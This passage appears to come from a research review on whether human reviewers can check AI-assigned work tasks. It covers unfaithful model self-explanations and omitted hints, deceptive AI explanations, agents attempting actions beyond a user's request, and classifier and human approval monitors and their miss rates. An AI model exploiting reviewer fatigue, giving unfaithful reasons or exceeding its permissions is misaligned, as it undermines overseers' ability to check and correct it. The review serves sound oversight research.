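Another test, which needs no planted hint, is whether the stated reason predicts the model's other choices. If the app's stated reason for choosing a technician is that she was the nearest qualified person, it should choose someone else when a qualified colleague is nearer. If it still picks her, the stated reason was false or incomplete.

Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models. In one example, a model reads a patient's profile, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

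score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has added 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or about 33%.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions on medicine, business and ethics. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores from 11% to 37%. They helped most with diabetes cases (43%) and least with moral dilemmas (6%). So stated reasons carry information about how a model decides, but they leave most of the errors uncorrected.

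Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so this reasonable-sounding principle was not what decided the answer.

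Mayne and colleagues also tested for *introspection*, meaning that a model has information about its own workings that an outsider lacks. They replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the replacements still scored 28% to 33%, so most of the benefit came from reasoning that another model could have supplied without access to the first.

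The predictors in that experiment were language models, and people may benefit less from the same text. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants dropped a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that turned out not to matter. Reviewers who become much more confident but hardly more accurate are a poor safeguard. However, the group was small and GPT-4 is an old model, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a good explanation helps people today.

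### Causes that nobody planted

In ordinary use, the cause of a model's behaviour may be something neither the model nor its user would think to mention. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to see what makes the behaviour stop.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B said that a short piece of code would generate random numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing what the code did. A work app could make a similar mistake because of a misleading equipment label, and an explanation about pump maintenance would not reveal it.

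Looking inside the model could not replace this kind of experiment. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, and none improved its predictions. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one led to the other.

Training models to predict the effects of such edits on their own behaviour worked better, including on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. Training them to explain their behaviour in open-ended language gave mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that good results on hint tests may not carry over to more general questions. They cite the simulation training described above, which gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only two on more general questions.

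### What can clear a flag

These experiments all use exam questions, patient profiles, dilemmas, coding tasks or chat prompts. None tests the reason a system gives a worker for a task she is about to do. A later section covers answers that real workers have received. A model that scores well in these tests could do better or worse at a plant, where its instructions come from other programs and the company has an interest in getting the work done.

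A good average score would also not be enough in the valve case. If a model's reasons were faithful 90% of the time, the technician still couldn't tell whether the reason on her phone was one of the unfaithful 10%. Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

Even a faithful reason can be little help. A model may truthfully say that a scheduling agent requested a valve closure, but that agent may have the wrong valve number.

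A task supported only by a model's own explanation should therefore count as having no checked reason and stay flagged. A work order or permit can clear the flag because it links the task to its goal and the technician can check it without trusting the model.

The model can still help by finding the permit number, but the app should fetch the permit from the register and show the original. A summary by the model would bring back the problem. The model also shouldn't be able to create or edit permits, since a permit it wrote would only be its own account in a more official format.

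The planning agent's reasoning can still be useful as a warning. If it mentions that the permit does not cover the alarm, the app should hold the task. But the app should not release the task just because the reasoning doesn't mention the alarm. Young's models did not mention the hint in about three of every ten answers that it had changed, and training can make such omissions more common, as it did in Google's run. A company that wants to keep this warning should avoid rewarding or penalising what the reasoning contains.

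Engineers can also test the software without asking it for reasons. Suppose the message on a technician's phone gives the pump repair as the reason for closing valve 12. The engineers could cancel the repair in a copy of the planning system and see whether the instruction to close the valve disappears. If it does not, the repair was not the reason for the instruction.

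## Laboratory and online experiments on how people respond to reasons

The technician can't see what produced the sentence on her phone, so a false reason may persuade her as easily as a true one. Since the 1970s, researchers have given people different reasons for a request, a recommendation or a job and recorded what they did. Most of these experiments counted how many people went along.

### Empty reasons at a copier

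*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested whether people pay attention to the content of a reason. An experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to copy either 5 or 20 pages first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a placebo reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

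| Favour | No reason | Placebo reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 agreed (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Big | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The placebo reason gives the listener no information, since everyone at a copier has to make copies. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script in which they agree to a favour when given any reason, and that they start to think about the reason when the favour takes some effort.

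The groups were very small, however. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (Gelman, 2024), by a statistician, reports that the 33-point gap between no reason and the placebo for small favours has a standard error of 14 points. When both sizes of favour are combined, the gap is only 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The evidence that the placebo works better for small favours than for big ones is also weak (a difference of 33 points, with a standard error of 19). A man who knew the hypotheses ran about half of the sessions.

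Gelman also shows how later writers exaggerated the result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people accepted almost any statement with the general form of an explanation. But three-quarters of the people who heard the placebo reason for a big favour refused.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), a partial replication with different wording and conditions, found that people do listen to the reasons they are given. Experimenters again asked to go first at copying machines. In the first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the 1978 results. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

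In the copier study, the size of a favour depended on the effort it took, not on the harm it could do. If Langer's theory is right, a technician might treat silencing an alarm as a small favour because it takes only a few seconds, and accept an empty reason for doing it, even though it is the most dangerous part of her task.

### Empty reasons from software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted the copier experiment to a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended a salad for lunch, even though the mother disliked salad.

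Ten people got no explanations and ten got real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was. The other ten got placebo explanations, such as that the app needed these details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

| | No explanation | Placebo reason | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
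| Agreed that the scope and content of the explanations were just right | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues did not test for significance because the groups were so small. If the explanations made no difference to the choice of lunch, a gap as large as 0 against 4 would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The placebo text also had some content, because it said that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

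Even so, the experiment is a warning for a work app that asks users whether they are happy with its explanations, because eight out of ten people were satisfied with text that told them almost nothing. In *Beyond Satisfaction*'s (2025) summary of Langer's idea, people notice when an explanation is missing but may be satisfied with a placebo. Requiring a stated reason for every task could therefore remove the complaints without informing anyone.

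Placebo reasons don't always work. Students in the negotiation-tree studies found them less convincing than real ones, perhaps because the students had already objected to the allocation and wanted an answer. Explanations of any kind can also affect opinions more than behaviour. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but did not accept significantly more of the AI's advice.

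Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments compare real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people are responding to the information or just to the presence of a reason.

### Telling workers what the work is for

Unlike the people in those experiments, the participants in Chandler and Kapelner's *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) were doing a job. Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. They had to click on the centre of every cell in medical images that contained 90 cells each. The first image paid 10 cents, and the rate fell by a cent per image until it reached 2 cents.

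The researchers told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers, and thanked the group for its help. They told a second group only to mark "objects of interest". A third group got the same instructions as the second, plus a warning that nobody would keep their work.

| | Told the purpose | Told no purpose | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 845 | 798 | 828 |
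| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Telling people the purpose of the work significantly increased both the share who did any work and the share who did a lot, compared with giving no purpose. It did not significantly affect accuracy in the two countries combined. Telling people their work would be discarded lowered accuracy but did not significantly change how much they did. The accuracy figures in the table average over workers. When Chandler and Kapelner gave each image equal weight, people told their work would be discarded were 7.2 percentage points less accurate than those given no purpose.

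The experiment was large and used real work, but the workers who were told its purpose were also thanked, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the purpose from that of the thanks. The accuracy figures cover only people who stayed to label an image, and the least careful workers may have left before then. Chandler and Kapelner expect the results to apply to other short-term work, but not to long-term jobs.

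Of the workers who weren't told what the task was for, 76.2% did it, and the share was nearly as high among those who learned that it was pointless. So workers' willingness to carry out an unexplained task is hardly evidence that they have judged it to be worthwhile or safe. One worker who was given no purpose assumed that the objects were cells, so people may also guess at what they haven't been told.

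The stated purpose was apparently untrue. The researchers had made ten look-alike images with photo-editing software for an economics experiment, so the labels would not have helped anyone find tumours. The workers had no way to check this, and the story still brought in more work. Nobody was harmed, but a requester with something to hide could use the same method.

A good purpose can also satisfy customers too easily. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) combines a field experiment at a technology firm with several online experiments. Participants saw explanations of an algorithm's purpose as fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. A technician might similarly approve of repairing a pump and overlook that the repair involves switching off an alarm.

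### Couriers and the cost of a long answer

Gig workers have to read explanations between jobs or in traffic. In *Demystifying AI for the Workforce*, Yang, Lu and Cooke (2026) ran an experiment with 1,107 workers from a major food-delivery platform in China to test which kinds of explanation they accept.

The researchers varied the explanations in two ways. A factual explanation gives the factors behind a decision, while a counterfactual one describes what would have led to a different outcome. A local explanation gives details of one case, such as how late a particular delivery was, while a global one describes how the system works in general.

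*When AI Becomes Your Boss*, the researchers' own summary, reports that counterfactual explanations and local explanations each made workers more willing to accept the AI's decisions, but combining the two lowered acceptance. The researchers attribute this to cognitive overload. Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026) quotes Lu explaining that a worker given both explanations has to analyse the specific reason for a penalty while imagining how she could have avoided it.

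Privacy International demands much the same combination, in the form of personalised reasons that include which inputs would have changed the outcome. A platform could still meet this demand by giving part of the explanation first and leaving the rest for the courier to read once he has stopped.

Lower acceptance isn't necessarily a bad result. A courier may reject a decision because the explanation confused him, or because he now has enough information to see that the decision was unfair, and a researcher who measures only acceptance can't tell which.

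In the researchers' example, a rider called Alex is hurrying through traffic when his rating drops. A technical message would compare his delays with the global average and his acceptance rate with the optimum. The researchers prefer a message that advises him to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. Alex can understand and use this advice, but it doesn't explain why his rating fell or help him find out whether the drop was a mistake. It also pushes him to accept orders faster, which would leave him less time to ask questions about them.

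### Choosing not to know

Some people would rather not see a reason. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender that was making real $10,000 loans. There were 2,512 participants, according to Rand (2026), *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*. The borrowers were unemployed and came in pairs. In each pair, an AI had put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

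In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see loan risk scores when they had the option, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them. Participants who earned a bonus if the loan was repaid were keener than the others to see the scores but more likely to avoid the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanations.

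The explanations could reveal that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, and participants who learned this were more likely to override it. Chan argues that participants with a bonus at stake avoided learning this. To test the idea, he replaced race and gender with an irrelevant detail. The study's public registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), gives the planned detail as whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two pay groups then almost disappeared, so the bonus had not simply made people too impatient to read the explanations.

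A second experiment removed the moral conflict. An AI had labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, participants now had grounds to ignore the label. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers explicitly guided participants through the logic, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

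The participants were online volunteers deciding about other people's loans, and a technician whose own safety is involved has more reason than they did to want an explanation. The loan officers are more like a supervisor whose bonus depends on finishing jobs on time. If the supervisor's screen has a "show reason" button, she might not press it, because a bad reason would oblige her to stop the work.

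The second experiment is also relevant to the technician. Suppose she has heard that a contractor swapped the tags on two valves. She should now be more interested in how the app chose valve 12, but she might feel she already knows enough. So if workers rarely click "why?", a company can't conclude that they don't need the answer.

### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Language models can now produce a page of reasoning for any recommendation. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how people respond to such reasoning when they have information the AI lacks, like the technician who can see a colleague's arm inside a machine.

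In one experiment, 752 participants acted as hiring managers and judged 40 candidates. They first studied ten past decisions to learn what made a good hire. For each new candidate, they made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents for each correct answer. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a short piece of reasoning, and a third saw a long piece.

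In the first 20 rounds, participants had the same information as the AI, namely ratings for education and experience. In the last 20, they also got a rating for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
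| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone did better with the extra rating, but those who saw the AI's reasoning benefited less because they deferred to the AI more often. The effect is modest but still worrying, because participants had already decided for themselves and knew exactly what the AI was missing. Shortening the reasoning didn't solve the problem. The task was artificial, participants got no feedback between rounds, and they couldn't ask the AI whether it had considered something. Experts in a real job might rely on the AI less, or more if its reasoning used the right jargon.

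Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes an experiment with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. It suggests that even experienced people may make worse decisions when an AI's recommendations come with explanations than when they don't. AI systems can also use explanations to deceive people deliberately, as the title of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) indicates.

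Some explanations help people resist bad advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) used mazes, with explanations that either highlighted the AI's path or described it in words. The written version takes more effort to check because the reader has to trace it on the maze. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared explanations based on the features behind a prediction with explanations based on examples. The feature-based explanations increased over-reliance on the AI and did not improve decisions. The example-based ones led to better decisions than the feature-based ones, and helped people and the AI together do better than either alone. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when people can use it to check the answer.

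The effect of an explanation also depends on how much the reader already knows. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) grouped people by how familiar they were with the problem. Those who knew how to solve it did very well with a summary of the model's reasoning and rarely trusted a wrong answer. The same summary was the most harmful type of explanation tested for people who were less sure but not completely lost. People with no idea how to solve the problem did better with explanations than with the solution alone. An app's explanations could therefore work well when a plant tests them on its senior engineers and badly when it gives them to technicians with partial knowledge.

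### Measuring the right refusals

Chen and colleagues' results show why acceptance is a poor measure of whether a reason is adequate. Displaying the AI's reasoning increased agreement in both halves of their experiment, so both would have looked successful if only agreement had been recorded. In the first half, the increased agreement improved accuracy a little, because the AI was better at the task than people with the same information. In the second half, it made people fail to use some of what they knew.

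Questionnaires about trust have a similar weakness. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more also followed its advice more, but differences in trust explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. Even a perfect correlation would only have shown that trust scores predict how often people follow the AI's advice.

How often people accept a task measures how persuasive the reason for it is. To find out whether a reason is adequate, researchers should give people a mixture of good and bad tasks and count how often they accept the good ones and refuse the bad ones. Some studies already measure part of this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), for example, defines over-reliance as the share of cases in which people follow an incorrect recommendation. But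 a worker who refused every task would get a perfect score on that measure, so researchers also need to count how often people accept good tasks.

The cost rule for human confirmation already has symbols for both. Let d be the share of bad tasks that workers refuse, and f the share of good tasks that they wrongly refuse. A reason helps workers tell the two apart if it increases

d − f

The score is 1 if workers refuse every bad task and no good ones, and 0 if they refuse good and bad tasks equally often, as they would by tossing a coin.

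Suppose researchers test three versions of the valve message and get these invented results. The last column assumes, as before, that one unexplained task in 500 is harmful, a harmful task costs $500,000, and wrongly refusing a good task costs $200.

| Version | Good tasks accepted | Bad tasks refused | d − f | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 70% | 30% | 0 | $760 |
| Placebo reason | 90% | 10% | 0 | $920 |
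| Permit that workers can look up | 90% | 80% | 0.7 | $220 |

The placebo increases acceptance of good tasks from 70% to 90%, but workers also accept more of the bad tasks, so the average loss rises by $160. A company that measured only acceptance might mistake this for an improvement. The permit does as well as the placebo on good tasks and far better on bad ones.

The loss column is necessary because d − f weights the two kinds of mistake equally. At the plant, missing a bad task is much worse than delaying a good one, so a reason that led workers to refuse more tasks of both kinds could reduce the loss without improving the score.

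An experiment of this sort would have to plant bad tasks, because at a rate of one in 500 most participants would never see one. Researchers could plant them in a simulator, using wrong valve numbers, permits that omit the alarm and false explanations that pass every test of wording. Participants would need the same ways to check a task that they have at work, such as the permit register and a colleague on the phone. They should also be able to hold a task and ask a question, as real technicians can, rather than only accept or refuse it. The bad tasks would have to be fairly rare, because people who expect half the tasks to be bad will check more carefully than on an ordinary shift.

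## How often human reviewers catch a dangerous request

Anthropic has run an experiment much like the one just described, using software commands instead of valves. Its program Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and it used to ask permission before running most of them. In August 2026, the company changed the default for many customers so that a second model, called a classifier, decides which commands to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change by comparing the classifier with people.

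### One dangerous command in a long session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

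The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous requests early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length.

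The fall from 17% to 5% looks like *approval fatigue*, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. But even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so most of the problem was there before they had time to tire. Those early failures could be due to *automation bias* (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), ignorance of what the command did, or a sensible belief that a test environment contains nothing worth protecting, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

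In the cost rule for human confirmation, a catch rate of 13.6% would leave 86% of the expected loss in place. A plant shouldn't simply adopt that figure, though. Anthropic was justifying a product change that also lets its agents work longer without interruption. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. Anthropic published no figure for how often testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate *d − f*, the measure of how well they told good requests from bad ones. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, they may account for some of the decline that looks like fatigue.

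The danger in these prompts was also visible in the text to someone who understood the command. But "Close valve 12 and silence its alarm for 40 minutes" looks routine whether or not it is dangerous. A reviewer at the plant might therefore do worse than the testers, unless she could check something besides the wording of the request.

The programmer Simon Willison responded to the study the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepted that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. Nobody appears to have repeated the tester study.

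### When people do better

The closest independent experiment took place a few days before Anthropic published its results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

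The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, for a *d − f* of about 0.54. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 13.6%, so their *d − f* could not have been higher than 0.136.

Several differences could account for the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were excessive, whereas each of Anthropic's testers met one planted command among many ordinary ones. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and supervising the assistant was the participants' only job. The excessive actions were also milder than the planted commands, and some people may have welcomed them. Of these actions, participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight 88% of the time, but a public post announcing that the user was travelling only 21%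 of the time.

More effort doesn't guarantee a better check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing AI agents actively tested the work and looked over the results, but they missed hidden defects because they never ran the check that would have revealed them, or sometimes because they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. A plant manager therefore couldn't identify weak checks by asking supervisors how sure they were or by counting the screens they opened.

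### Single prompts and whole plans

According to records of ordinary use published by Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

The difference in how users respond to plans and prompts has several possible explanations, so it doesn't establish that people review plans properly and prompts carelessly. A plan shows what the work is for, so the user can compare it with what she wanted, while a prompt may show only one command. If this explains the difference, it supports telling reviewers a task's purpose. Users may also have more attention to spare for each plan because plans arrive less often. Or plans may be wrong more often, because a plan is a first attempt at interpreting a request, while later commands follow from a plan the user has already corrected.

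In Anthropic's records, users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of commands. Perfect reviewers would produce these rates if exactly those shares were unacceptable, but careless reviewers could produce the same rates if more of the commands were bad. The records can't distinguish these explanations because they contain only what users decided, not whether they were right. An experiment could do so by planting the same bad step in prompts with and without a stated purpose and varying how often the prompts appear.

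A rejection can also be ambiguous, since a reviewer who rejects a plan may want only one step changed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since these may reflect fatigue. Participants adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had.

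Other evidence suggests that careful people can be careless about approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts, but the result gives little support to the idea that warning people about incidents is enough to make them review prompts closely.

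According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Plant supervisors who get too many requests will probably look for a similar way to avoid them.

### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospitals have a longer record of people clicking through warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software may warn that it interacts badly with another drug the patient takes, but the doctor can usually override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. Prescribers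 at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

A doctor may have a good reason to override an alert, such as knowing that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years or planning to monitor her. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that evaluators judged anywhere from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. Because that range is so wide, an override rate alone is almost useless for measuring how many dangerous prescriptions doctors let through.

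The override rate is also a poor measure of fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one stated how to measure alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, who wrote the paper, point out that tired doctors would be expected to override all types of alert at similar rates. Where the rates differ, doctors may be misjudging one kind of risk, or the alert may be badly designed. They recommend looking for a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is closer to this measure than any override rate, although it happened within single sessions.

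The alerts' benefit to patients is uncertain. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The data are compatible with anything from 44% lower odds of such an interaction to 34% higher odds.

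Drug alerts and permission prompts both interrupt people who are trying to finish something else. Most of them concern acts that turn out to be harmless, and one click usually makes them go away. But a doctor who overrides an alert trusts her own judgement over the machine's, while a developer who approves a command trusts the machine. Automation bias would make doctors follow alerts too readily and developers approve commands too readily, so the 80% override rate is not evidence of automation bias. The doctor also has a chart, a patient and a warning that names the danger. A supervisor who receives an unexplained valve task has none of these, so her job may be harder than the doctors' record suggests.

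### Making it harder to click through

A Shanghai hospital's records show what happens when an override takes more than a click. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024. The software handled them at three levels:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Share of flagged prescriptions stopped |
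|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.9% |

The hospital didn't assign these levels at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of problem at each level. Also, a stopped prescription wouldn't necessarily have hurt anyone.

The software stopped 40.9% of the flagged prescriptions that had no documented reason but only 3.1% of those that had one. Some of these reasons were no doubt good, but the software could not check them. A required "purpose" field in a work app has the same weakness.

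At the warning level, a pharmacist sometimes reviewed the doctor's reason. If the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the prescription went ahead. The time ran out in 295 of the 1,384 cases that went to a pharmacist. A flag, by contrast, leaves the task on hold until someone acts. In 60 cases the doctor rejected the pharmacist's objection, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead.

Another hospital made doctors contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, before they could override a drug interaction alert. The doctors had to listen to the pharmacist's reasons first, so they knew about the danger. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* reports that they still overrode 65.3% of alerts.

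### What a "confirm" button lets a person do

Companies often describe any system that involves a person as having a "human in the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses an idea from the theory of computation to divide such systems into three kinds. It treats the machine as a program that sometimes pauses to consult a person, and calls a question to that person a *real query* if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The power to stop the machine doesn't count, since stopping produces no result.

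Their example is a program that plans a driver's route. The last column applies the classification to the valve:

| Arrangement | Real queries | Route planner | Valve task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects one route | The supervisor presses "confirm" or "reject" |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver chooses from several routes | She chooses valve 11, valve 12 or waiting for the next shift |
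| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The planner asks about the trip as it works, and may suggest a train | The app asks what she knows about the line and revises the job as she answers |

In trivial monitoring, a person triggers or blocks an output that the machine has already chosen. Being able to block it can still be valuable. A technician who sees a colleague's arm inside a machine needs only a "reject" button. But if a supervisor knows only what the message says, pressing "confirm" just attaches her name to it.

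Effective oversight therefore requires more than the button. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for it from earlier work. The person must understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, have the power to intervene effectively, and have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. They also sort failures into five groups by whether the fault lies in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressures such as unreasonable laws.

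One accident can involve all five. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road. A driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, but the car had given the driver nothing to do for the previous 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and misclassified the pedestrian for 4.1 seconds. It gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The driver, who had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The driver nominally had the power to intervene throughout, and the law later held the driver liable and not the company.

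Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because the person learns something about what the machine is doing from each question and can contribute what she knows. They accept that long exchanges are tiring, that a person can answer many small questions and still have very little influence, and that it becomes harder to work out whose decision caused a failure.

Their argument is theoretical, and Yan's experiment gives a reason for caution, because participants who asked to decide for themselves did not decide more carefully. A further group of 35 participants wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things, which gave them more say than a row of buttons would. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked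 about. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than the group that reviewed every action case by case. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

### What a reviewer needs

The evidence points to five conditions for a useful check, but researchers have tested some of them much better than others:

| What the reviewer needs | Evidence | How well tested |
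|---|---|---|
| Few requests | Testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts (Anthropic), but cutting prompts from 18 to 10 did not help (Yan) | Partly |
| Independent information | People judge AI advice better when they can check it, as with a path through a maze | In other tasks, not with held tasks |
| Time | A fifth of pharmacist reviews ran past 30 seconds (Tang and colleagues) | No comparison of time limits |
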